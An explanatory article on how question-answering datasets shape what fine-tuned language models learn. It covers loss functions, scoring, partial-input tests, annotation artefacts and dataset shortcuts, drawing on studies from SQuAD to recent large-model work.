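# What question-answering training data teaches a fine-tuned language model

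## What is a question-answering dataset, and what is a model meant to learn from it?

A question-answering dataset is a collection of questions, each with an answer that its makers accept as correct and often with a passage containing that answer. Researchers use these datasets to train programs to answer questions and to measure how well they do it. Most of these programs are now language models, which are neural networks first trained on a very large body of text to predict words from the words around them. This first stage is called pre-training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it is called supervised when the model learns to imitate given answers.

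Most of the well-known datasets are meant to teach and test reading. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this aim with a passage about the weather, which mentions water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" A reader finds the phrase, sees that "under" introduces a cause here rather than a location, and answers "gravity". The training example contains only the passage, the question and the answer. It leaves out the steps the reader took, which the model may or may not learn through fine-tuning.

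### The training step

Fine-tuning repeats the same cycle many times. The model receives a question, with or without a passage, and assigns probabilities to possible answers. The training program uses the probability of the reference answer recorded in the dataset to compute a penalty called the loss. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) slightly to lower the loss, which makes the reference answer more likely next time.

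The usual loss is cross-entropy. Over $N$ examples, with question $q_i$, passage $c_i$ (if there is one) and reference answer $a_i$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q_i, c_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the reference answer a probability of 0.25 incurs a loss of 1.39 on that example. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.9 it is 0.11, and at 1 it is zero.

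A model that writes its answer word by word calculates the answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words, so the log probability is a sum over those words. A model that marks the answer inside a passage predicts the positions of the answer's first and last words. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) trained their models in *NewsQA* this second way, maximising the log likelihood of the two positions, which is the same as minimising $-\log p(\text{start}) - \log p(\text{end})$.

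The formula uses only the probability the model gives the right answer, not how the model finds it. Suppose that a question begins with "when" and the passage contains a single date. One model works through the passage and another simply picks the date, but both give the right answer a probability of 0.9. Both incur a loss of 0.11, so training on this example doesn't favor either method. Only examples on which the two methods lead to different answers can favor one, so what the model learns depends heavily on which examples the dataset contains.

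The amount of training can be modest. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) fine-tuned a 110-million-parameter version of the language model BERT with two passes through each dataset, in batches of 24 examples. For a dataset of 130,000 training questions, this means roughly eleven thousand updates to the model's parameters.

### Formats and scores

The weather question is an example of extractive question answering, in which the answer is a stretch of words copied from a supplied passage. The model chooses among all such stretches, and a 120-word passage contains 7,260 of them.

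In a multiple-choice dataset, the model chooses from a short list of answers. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the passage states that a park "is open from 8 am to 5 pm" and the question asks how many hours a day it is open, with the options eight, nine, ten and eleven. The correct answer, nine, is not in the passage, so the model cannot copy it, but random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

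In closed-book question answering, the model gets no passage and must answer from what is stored in its parameters. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) uses question-answer pairs such as "Where is Paris located?" and "France".

A dataset built for one format can be converted to another, but the choices made in the conversion affect what the model learns. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) describes two ways to train a closed-book model on Natural Questions, a dataset that came with Wikipedia pages. Some of its questions have several answers, such as "Who are the members of the Beatles?" In the first method, the model learns to give only the first listed answer, and any listed answer counts as correct. In the second, it learns to list all four Beatles and gets credit only for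 a complete list.

Two scores recur throughout this literature. Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Sen and Saffari prefer F1 because they want to give some credit to a model that selects "Charles III" when the reference is "King Charles III". Exact match gives that answer 0. For F1, both of the model's two words are in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1, and two of the reference's three words are in the model's answer, so recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

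$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{1 + \tfrac{2}{3}} = 0.8$$

Both scores ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions, usually given out of 100.

F1 measures only word overlap, so "Charles II" would score 0.5 against "Charles III", although it names a different king. Exact match has the opposite problem, because it can reject answers that are essentially correct. When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared one person's SQuAD answers with other people's, they got an exact match of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

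Questions without an answer need their own scoring rule. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives 1 for declining to answer such a question and 0 for any other response. A program that never answers therefore scores 48.9 out of 100 on the paper's test set, because nearly half the questions are unanswerable.

### How the main datasets came about

The datasets differ a lot in size and subject, but the most important difference here is what the person asking the question could see.

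Crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, wrote the questions in SQuAD 1.1 with the source text in front of them. They took about four minutes to read a Wikipedia paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight the answers. The instructions asked for questions in the workers' own words, and the web page disabled copying and pasting. Even so, *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) remarks that the workers often borrowed part of the paragraph to make a question.

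SQuAD 2.0 keeps those questions and adds 53,775 that the paragraph does not answer. Crowd workers wrote these too, with the paragraph in view. Each question had to mention things the paragraph discusses, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act and a 1937 treaty on whaling, but doesn't name the treaty. A worker asked for the treaty's name, to which the Act is the tempting wrong answer.

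RACE consists of English exams that teachers in China wrote for students aged 12 to 18. Lai and colleagues collected them from three public websites and dropped questions that relied on pictures or did not have exactly four options. The teachers phrased the options freely, so the correct one does not have to use the passage's wording.

For NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues deliberately showed one group of crowd workers only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, and these workers wrote questions about what they would like to know. A second group looked for the answers in the full article, and a third chose among the candidate answers when the second group disagreed. In total, 9.5% of the questions had no answer in the article.

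*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) turns the same idea into a conversation between a "student", who saw the title of a Wikipedia section and the opening paragraph of the article, and a "teacher", who saw the section itself and replied with excerpts from it. About a fifth of the questions have no answer. Many make little sense alone, such as "Was he the star?", which the student asks after an exchange about a Daffy Duck cartoon. This dependence on context matters for later results because Sen and Saffari dropped the conversation and treated every QuAC question as a separate item.

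The questions in Natural Questions are Google searches by people who weren't writing for a dataset. Each search had at least eight words, was made by several users within a short time, and returned a Wikipedia page among the top five results. Annotators marked a long answer on the page, usually a paragraph, and a short answer within it, if they could find them. They found a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short or yes/no answer for 36%.

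TriviaQA also uses questions written before the evidence was collected. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, took questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then gathered web pages and Wikipedia articles and kept those that contained the answer. A page can contain the right words without supporting the answer. When the researchers checked a sample, the evidence answered the question in 79.7% of cases for Wikipedia and 75.4% for the web. The remaining examples reward a model for picking out an answer that the text does not establish.

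In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built EntityQuestions to test search systems. They took up to 1,000 facts for each of 24 relations from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as subject, relation and object, and turned them into questions using one fixed template per relation. The place-of-birth template, for example, yields "Where was Arve Furset born?" Gekhman and colleagues later used the dataset's training portion for closed-book fine-tuning.

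The table gives sizes and average passage lengths. The lengths for SQuAD, NewsQA and the paragraphs of Natural Questions come from Sen and Saffari, who used versions they had converted to a common format.

| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Questions | Average passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Crowd workers looking at the paragraph | 107,785 | about 120 words |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, plus writers of unanswerable questions | about 151,000 | 120 words |
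| RACE | Teachers, for school exams | 97,687 | about 320 words |
| NewsQA | Crowd workers who saw headline and summary | 119,633 | 709 words |
| QuAC | Crowd workers who saw title and introduction | 98,407 | 401 tokens (words and punctuation marks) |
| Natural Questions | Google users | 323,045 | a whole Wikipedia page; 96 words if only the long answer |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | 95,956 | 2,895 words |
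| EntityQuestions | Templates filled from Wikidata | 81,700 for training, in the 12 relations that Gekhman and colleagues used | none in closed-book use |

### Shortcuts, artefacts and tests from elsewhere

A teacher writing a multiple-choice test may word the right option more carefully than the wrong ones, so that the right option is usually the longest. A pupil who notices this can pass without studying. Choosing the longest option is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on much of a dataset without the skill the dataset was meant to teach. The difference in length is an annotation artefact, a pattern that gives away the answer and comes from how people (or models) wrote the data.

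The pupil will also do well on the same teacher's next test, even if all the questions are new. A test by another teacher would be more revealing. In machine learning, this is called an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source than the training data. Models are usually tested on data from the same source, which is like giving the pupil the first teacher's next test. SQuAD, for example, randomly assigns 80% of its articles to training and the rest to development and testing, so the same kind of worker wrote all the questions under the same instructions.

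A dataset can allow shortcuts even when its questions are carefully written. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can select whatever stretch of text seems most related to the question without checking that the text supports it as the answer, as Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang point out. Trischler and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind, which picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question, giving rare words more weight. It found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of questions in SQuAD and 35.4% in NewsQA. NewsQA articles are longer, which makes the task harder, but the gap remained when the researchers joined SQuAD texts together to reach a similar length. A model that finds the right sentence must still pick the right words in it.

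"Out-of-distribution" test data can differ from the training data a little or a lot. Sen and Saffari fine-tune a model on one dataset and test it on four others, with different writers, passages and subjects. Gekhman and colleagues stay within EntityQuestions, training on 12 relations and testing on 7 others, so the questions remain short and templated and only the kind of fact changes. They exclude "Where did [E] die?" (where [E] stands for a name) from the test because training includes the similar question "Where was [E] born?" A good result on their test is weaker evidence that a skill carries over than a good result on Sen and Saffari's.

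### From a single task to one ingredient among many

In the earlier studies, fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset produced a model for that task only. Sen and Saffari's five BERT models, one per dataset, are typical. Each takes a question and a passage and returns either a stretch of the passage or no answer.

With large language models, question-answer pairs became one part of a larger mixture of fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) describe supervised fine-tuning as one step in bringing a large model's behaviour into line with what its developers want. The model trains on many kinds of instructions, with responses from human annotators or other models, and is often then trained on human preferences between responses. In their experiments, the researchers use closed-book questions in place of this mixture because simple facts are easier to control than open-ended instructions,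 since they can check whether the model could already state a fact before fine-tuning.

A model fine-tuned on SQuAD is meant to learn to find an answer in a text it has never seen. In the closed-book experiments, the model has no text to search, and Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions about subjects that also appear in the test. To answer a test question correctly, the model must use a fact it learned in pre-training.

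## How much of the question and the passage does a fine-tuned model use?

A model fine-tuned on a reading dataset receives a question and a passage, but it can lower its loss without using all of either. Researchers check for this with partial-input tests, in which they delete part of the input, such as the question, and measure how often the model still gives the reference answer.

### What a partial-input test can prove

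*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) describes a test that uses a model $f$, an input $x$ with reference answer $y$, and an operation $\sigma$ that removes something a reader would supposedly need, such as word order. If $f(x) = y$ and $f(\sigma(x)) = y$, then $x$ is solvable without whatever $\sigma$ removed. One model's success is enough to show this. A failure is much weaker evidence that the removed information is necessary, because another model might succeed on the same input, or this one might have failed only because the altered text is unlike its training data.

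A model that can answer from the word "when" alone may still use the rest of the question when it's there. Success on this test is therefore better evidence about the question than about how the model handles complete inputs. It still matters for training, because such an example does little to reward reading the full input.

A partial-input score also needs a baseline, because the model could be right by chance or already know the answer. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that models beat random guessing even without the passage, and attributed this to world knowledge. If some questions have no answer, a model can also earn points just by declining to answer.

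Researchers can remove part of the input only during testing, or during training as well. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, removed it in both, so their models could learn to use whatever remained. They removed the question from SQuAD 1.1 by pairing each passage and its original answer with a randomly assigned question. They removed the passage by replacing its text with random words and scattering the answers among them. QANet, a leading model at the time, scored 79.1 F1 on the real data, 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage.

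Other datasets were worse tests of reading comprehension. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb, one of Kaushik and Lipton's models got 55.7% right without the story and 52.5% with it. Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed.

### Cutting the question

Sen and Saffari trained their five BERT models on complete examples and shortened the questions only at test time. They cut "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who was", then to "Who", and then removed the question entirely. The table gives the F1 scores for these tests and for two others, in which they shuffled the passage's sentences or added a meaningless word to the question.

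| Test set | Complete input | First half of question | First word | No question | Sentences shuffled | Filler word added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 56.5 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 64.5 | 67.6 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 32.4 | 31.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 48.2 | 54.8 |

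The SQuAD model seems to keep 65% of its score without the question, and it scores much higher with no question words than with one. Sen and Saffari attribute this jump to the unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues count 5,945 unanswerable questions among the 11,873 in this test set (50.1%). A program that always declines to answer would therefore score 50.1, slightly more than the model's 49.5 without the question.

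Sugawara and colleagues ran the same test in 2019 on a larger version of BERT and found that it declined every question, which gave it a score of 50.1. On SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, their model's score fell from 91.5 to 12.0 without the question. That is close to the 14.8 Kaushik and Lipton found with a different model and method. SQuAD models need the question, and the 49.5 is not evidence against this.

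The same doubt hangs over the rest of the no-question column, because all five test sets contain unanswerable questions:

- In QuAC they make up about 20% of the evaluation questions, according to *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention. The model scored 20.2.
- In TriviaQA the share must be at least 22%. The model scored 58.7 overall but only 46.8 on answerable questions, and even a perfect record on the others couldn't close that gap if there were fewer of them. Its no-question score was 30.4.
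- In Natural Questions the share is probably about a quarter, since Sen and Saffari used only the 49% of questions with a long answer, and just 36% have a short or yes/no one. The model scored 32.7.

Most of that column probably measures how many unanswerable questions each test set contains.

The first-word result for Natural Questions is harder to attribute to unanswerable questions. If about a quarter of the questions have no answer and the model correctly declined all of them, it would still need an F1 of about 32 on the rest to reach 50.3, after seeing only a word like "who" or "when" from each question. Sen and Saffari's version of the dataset makes this easier because it supplies only the paragraph where an annotator had found the answer. A whole Wikipedia page would contain many more people and dates to choose from.

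On TriviaQA, giving the model the first word of the question raises its score by only 1.4 points over giving it no question. Sen and Saffari note that an older model, BiDAF, dropped to 12.5 on this dataset when given one word, while BERT scored 31.8, and they suggest that BERT may have overfitted more. But the BiDAF test, unlike BERT's, gave no credit for declining to answer, so the two scores aren't comparable.

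### Picking an answer by its type

The BiDAF figures come from *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018), which tested twelve datasets. One of its SQuAD examples is the question "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains one date, November 2014, and BiDAF gave it as the answer when given only the word "When" from the question.

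Such cases are a minority in SQuAD 1.1. BiDAF's F1 was 14.9 with one word of the question, 25.0 with two, 44.6 with four and 77.2 with the whole question. With two words, it scored an F1 of at least 0.5 on 22.4% of the questions. The researchers also sorted the questions into easy and hard sets and checked 30 from each by hand. Even in the easy set, only 23% of the SQuAD questions had a single candidate of the right type. For the others, the model must have used something else, such as the wording around the answer.

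Sen and Saffari tested a simple rule instead of a model. The rule returns the first person in the passage if the question begins with "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organization, event or work of art for "what". It scored 35.9 on Natural Questions, about half of BERT's score, and 30.0 on SQuAD, 25.2 on TriviaQA, 17.2 on QuAC and 11.3 on NewsQA. The low NewsQA score makes sense, since a long news article usually mentions several people and dates.

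A cruder rule, which always returns the first person named, scored 26.7 on SQuAD and 24.1 on Natural Questions. The SQuAD figure is suspiciously high. A rule that answers every question can score at most 49.9 on that test set, because it is wrong whenever there's no answer. To reach 26.7, it would have to be right on more than half of the answerable questions, even though these include questions about dates, places and quantities. More likely, the rule returned nothing when a paragraph named nobody, and the scoring program counted this as declining to answer. If so, part of the entity-rule scores also comes from credit for abstaining.

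### Shuffling the passage

Sen and Saffari next shuffled the sentences in each passage. Scores fell by 5.1 points on SQuAD, 0.9 on QuAC and 9.0 on Natural Questions. They infer that for many questions a model doesn't need to understand how the paragraph is organized.

A careful human reader wouldn't need to connect the sentences either. Each sentence is still intact, and earlier work cited by Sugawara and colleagues found that more than 90% of SQuAD questions need only one. The small drop shows that SQuAD rarely tests how sentences connect, not that the model fails to read the sentence it uses.

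Shuffling lowered scores much more on TriviaQA (20.0 points) and NewsQA (11.9). Sen and Saffari attribute this to length, since the passages in both datasets average over 700 words. The BERT models take in at most 384 tokens at a time, so they process a long passage in overlapping pieces, and shuffling can move two related sentences into different pieces. The models may also have learned that answers tend to come early in an article. Sen and Saffari say their results rule out a reliance on position, but the drops on these two datasets are large enough that it remains possible.

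Mixing up words is a harsher test. In their 2019 study, Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence of SQuAD 1.1, keeping the answer in one piece, and F1 fell from 91.5 to 62.1. When they also trained the model on shuffled sentences, it recovered to 82.4. So about twenty of the twenty-nine lost points came from the strangeness of the text, and only nine from what the shuffling had destroyed. (Even those nine may be an underestimate. To protect the answer, the researchers cut sentences into chunks of the answer's length, and a retrained model could learn to look for chunk boundaries.)

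The model could also use cues that people couldn't. When all the words in the passage were shuffled, human annotators could still find a reason for the answer in 30% of a sample of 20 questions from RACE, the school-exam dataset. The model answered 75% of the same 20 questions correctly. Each question had four options, and Sugawara and colleagues suspect that the model exploited patterns in the options and their relation to the passage.

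### Training on wrong answers

Sen and Saffari also corrupted the training data. They replaced the answers to 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings of the same length from the same passage, trained new models, and tested them on clean data. The F1 scores cover answerable questions only.

| Dataset | Clean training | 10% random | 50% random | 90% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
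| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 32.1 |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 2.0 |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 36.6 | 10.9 | 0.0 |

They call SQuAD and Natural Questions "suspiciously robust". They argue that random strings seem unlikely to teach a model anything, so some test questions must be trivial to answer without reading comprehension.

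SQuAD 2.0 has 86,821 answerable training questions, so even if 90% of them were given wrong answers, about 8,700 would still have the correct one. The correct answers follow a consistent pattern, while the wrong ones are scattered. A 120-word paragraph has about 113 three-word strings that don't overlap with a given three-word answer. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over those strings, the correct string is the training answer 10% of the time, and any particular wrong string about 0.8% of the time. A model minimizes cross-entropy by matching these frequencies, so it should still give the correct string about twelve times the probability of any other. It could do this by reading the passage or by using a shortcut.

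A better comparison, which Sen and Saffari didn't report, would be a model trained on just those 8,700 correct examples. If it did about as well as the noisy model, or better, the 32.1 wouldn't be suspicious.

The collapse on the other datasets is also ambiguous. The unanswerable questions were left unchanged, so as the noise grew, "no answer" became the most reliable label in the data. A model that learned to decline every question would score exactly 0.0 on the answerable ones, which is the score on TriviaQA. Random phrases would occasionally share a word with the reference answer and so score above zero.

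Passage length is a plausible explanation for the difference between datasets. The two that survived have average passages of 120 and 96 words, while the other three average 395 or more. A model may need fewer correct examples to learn where answers are in short passages, whatever method it learns, because there are fewer places to look.

### Adding a word that means nothing

Sen and Saffari inserted a filler word ("really", "definitely" or "actually") before the main verb of questions, as in "Who really was the Norse leader". Scores fell by about 2 points on TriviaQA and QuAC, and by 5 to 6 on the other three datasets, so the models do respond to the words of the question, including ones they should ignore. But all except the SQuAD model often gave the same answer when the question was negated, which shows they are less sensitive to some words that matter.

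Sen and Saffari point out that the SQuAD model scored higher after training with 50% random answers (73.9) than on questions with a filler word (69.5). But the first score covers only answerable questions, and the second covers all questions. Relative to the matching baselines, random answers lowered the score by 4.6 points and the filler word lowered it by 6.1, so the filler word still did more damage, but by a smaller margin than in the raw scores.

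### Questions meant to need two passages

Some datasets spread the evidence across several paragraphs to make models read more. HotpotQA has about 113,000 "multi-hop" questions, which are supposed to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the standard version, each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones, called distractors.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a BERT model that can't combine information from different paragraphs. It processes each question's ten paragraphs separately, proposes an answer from each, and keeps the answer from the paragraph it scores as most likely to contain one. It reached 67.1 F1, when the best systems were just under 70.

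In one of their examples, the question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve was set up to protect. The model is supposed to learn from the paragraph about the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find the old name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the paragraph about bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the paragraph about the reserve is unnecessary.

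People can do this too. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on a sample of 200 questions with all ten paragraphs, and 82.1 when the researchers withheld one of the two that were supposedly essential. This is strong evidence that the weakness lies in the questions and not in some quirk of BERT. Min and colleagues then examined 100 questions by hand:

- 27 really needed both paragraphs.
- 35 were solvable from one because the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example.
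- 26 contained more clues than necessary, so that part of the question was enough.
- 8 were ordinary one-step questions, and the remaining 4 had faulty answers.

These were all "bridge" questions, where one paragraph leads to the other. HotpotQA also has comparison questions, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" On the comparison questions that clearly needed two facts, the single-paragraph model scored 54.5, close to chance.

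*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) reports a similar result for a model that scores each sentence separately. The model picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for a random choice. For WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset, the figure was 66%. One question asks which city is home to the head office of a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family. A reader should first have to learn that the family runs the Oberoi Group, but the sentence that names Delhi also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words. Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these percentages are upper estimates of how many questions the model could answer.

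Min and colleagues tried stronger distractors as a remedy. They used their model to choose, from 50 candidates, the eight paragraphs it rated most likely to contain the answer. Its F1 dropped from 67.1 to 46.8 on these distractors, but rose to 60.1 after retraining on distractors chosen the same way. The model can't combine paragraphs, so it must have learned better cues within single paragraphs.

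HotpotQA is still a standard test in 2026, often in a harder form. *ConRAG* (2026) tests a system that must search 9,811 paragraphs pooled from 1,000 questions. In that pool, the bonobo paragraph would no longer be the only one about an animal. But a larger pool doesn't guarantee multi-hop reasoning. Min and colleagues' model still scored 53.1 when they gave it 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two intended ones.

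### Large language models

The models in these experiments are long out of date, and researchers now usually test large language models by prompting them, without first fine-tuning them on the dataset. In the closest recent counterpart, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from several language tests. Most of their data consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

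On MNLI, an older dataset written by crowd workers, a fine-tuned model from the BERT family kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, and seven large models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70%. On ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool strong models, each of these systems kept less than 30%. An eighth large model, Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept about the same share on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%), though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

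The large models might have memorized MNLI, so the researchers made 368 new items from text written after September 1, 2026. All eight models kept more of their accuracy on items written in MNLI's style than on items written to avoid its cues. This supports the older studies' main conclusion, that success on partial input depends heavily on how people wrote the dataset, and extends it to much larger models that were not fine-tuned for the task.

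Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had a scoring problem similar to the one with SQuAD's 49.5, but in the opposite direction. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one particular answer to 87% of the MNLI items. It kept only 22% of its performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after the researchers corrected for its preference for that answer.

There is fairly good evidence that large models use the text when they are given whole passages. *OKBench* (2025) consists of questions about recent news, which people guessed correctly only 10% of the time before reading the article. Models above roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters got nearly perfect scores when given the article.

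But the exact wording of a passage still affects models more than it should. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced Wikipedia passages in six question-answering datasets with other versions from the pages' edit histories that still contained the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, a 7-billion-parameter model got 71.1% right when the passage closely resembled the version in its training data, and 12.5% when it was least similar. Human accuracy showed no such decline.

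The 12.5% is far below the 50% expected from coin-flipping, probably because Wu and colleagues dropped every question that the model answered correctly without the passage. The remaining yes/no questions are mostly ones the model gets wrong without the passage, so a model that ignored the passage would score close to zero.

Worked examples in a prompt may not need their original passages. In *Lost in the Passage*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025) put four solved TriviaQA examples before the real question. Replacing the passages in those examples with random tokens, at a quarter of the length, raised F1 from 68.5 to 74.5 for one model and from 85.0 to 89.0 for another. Putting random answers in the examples cut the second model's score to 7.3. The real question always kept its passage, and the models didn't need the examples to show them how an answer follows from a text. The experiment didn't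 change the models' parameters, so fine-tuning on the same examples could have a different effect.

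## How does the making of a dataset leave clues to the answers?

Many of the clues that let a model answer questions while ignoring part of its input come from the people who wrote the data. Someone who writes hundreds of examples to the same instructions falls into habits, and a habit that appears more often with one answer than with the others becomes an annotation artefact.

### Habits of the writers

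The classic evidence comes from two datasets of sentence pairs, SNLI and the later MNLI. To build them, researchers gave crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write three more: one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone, without the originals. It picked the right label for 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, compared with 34 to 35% for always choosing the most common label.

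The workers seem to have relied on a few quick methods. One original sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence written for it is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", the possible one says she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the false one says she is "not taking money". True sentences tend to drop numbers and genders, or replace "dog" with "animal". Possible ones add a purpose, a cause or an adjective. False ones contain words like "nobody" and "never", or mention something, such as sleeping, that rules out the original activity. Even the word "cat" is a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the original sentences describe photos of dogs.

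Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence in an example about two dogs running through a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with true sentences in the finished dataset.

Certain words turn up too often with certain labels, though none of these sentences is wrong by itself. Negation is a clue in SQuAD 2.0 too, where it often marks a question as unanswerable. Gururangan and colleagues also tested three models that saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts, though some of the gap may exist because the remaining pairs are harder or more ambiguous in other ways.

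Writing habits also differ from person to person, and a few people often write most of a dataset. OpenBookQA's 5,457 science questions had 84 writers, one of whom wrote 24% of them, and CommonsenseQA's 11,096 questions had 132 writers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) fine-tuned BERT on these two datasets and on MNLI. Including the writer's identity with each example raised the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%.

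They then held out all the questions written by a group of five writers, trained the model on everyone else's, and compared its score with its score on a random test set of the same size. They repeated this for five groups per dataset. On OpenBookQA the model did worse on all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On CommonsenseQA the results ranged from 9.5 points worse to 6.5 points better, and on MNLI from 4.6 points worse to 2.5 points better. The 23-point drop is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only about 44 questions, but a drop in all five OpenBookQA groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

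Those writers might just have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30% of a writer's questions from the test set into the training data. If the questions were just hard, this shouldn't have helped much, but accuracy on both question-answering datasets rose by 10 to 20 points. However, they tested only the five most productive writers in each dataset, not the small groups with the largest drops. The OpenBookQA writers also worked from given scientific facts. If one person wrote several questions about the same fact, the model may have gained from the shared subject as well as the familiar style.

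Sample questions in the instructions can lead the workers who write a dataset to use the same wording. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the samples given to workers for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. On average, the most common wording in a dataset's samples appeared in 73% of those samples and about 60% of the questions workers then wrote. For the dataset Quoref, 36% of the samples asked for a name, in forms like "What is the name", and so did 57% of the training questions. Some of this repetition could reflect the task itself, but the common wording became much rarer when workers on Quoref and one other dataset got instructions without samples.

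A repeated pattern like "What is the name" gives the model a narrower range of questions to practise on, though it doesn't reveal the answer as "nobody" does. When Parmar and colleagues trained only on questions with the common wording, their smaller models averaged 55.9 F1 on test questions with that wording and 42.2 on the others. The larger models scored 54.5 and 50.0, and the researchers conclude that size helps.

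Much of that contrast comes from DROP, a dataset of numerical questions on which no larger model was tested. The score on DROP fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Without it, the smaller models average 52.6 and 44.0, so the larger models' gap is about half as wide as the smaller models' gap, rather than a third. Training on all the questions shrank the average gaps to 4.0 and 1.4 points.

### Measuring a clue

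Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test for whether a single word gives away the answer. They start from an assumption about what a fair test of language understanding looks like: no word, taken alone, should make any label more likely than the others. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. For a multiple-choice test, let $n$ be the number of options that contain the word, $\hat p$ the share of those options that are correct, and $p_0$ the share expected if the word gives nothing away. Then

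$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of chance fluctuations in $\hat p$, so $z$ is the distance from $p_0$ to $\hat p$ in units of that size.

Suppose that a word occurs in 400 options of a four-choice test, and that 140 of them are correct. Then $\hat p$ is 0.35, $p_0$ is 0.25, and

$$z = \frac{0.35 - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 400}} = \frac{0.10}{0.0217} \approx 4.6$$

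For one word chosen in advance, a value this high would occur by chance about twice in a million tries. But a dataset has thousands of words, and some will score high by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore raise the threshold as the number of words tested grows. For SNLI, with 28,000 words and an overall error rate of 1%, the threshold is a $z$ of about 5. The example word would just miss this threshold, but it would pass with 144 correct options out of 400.

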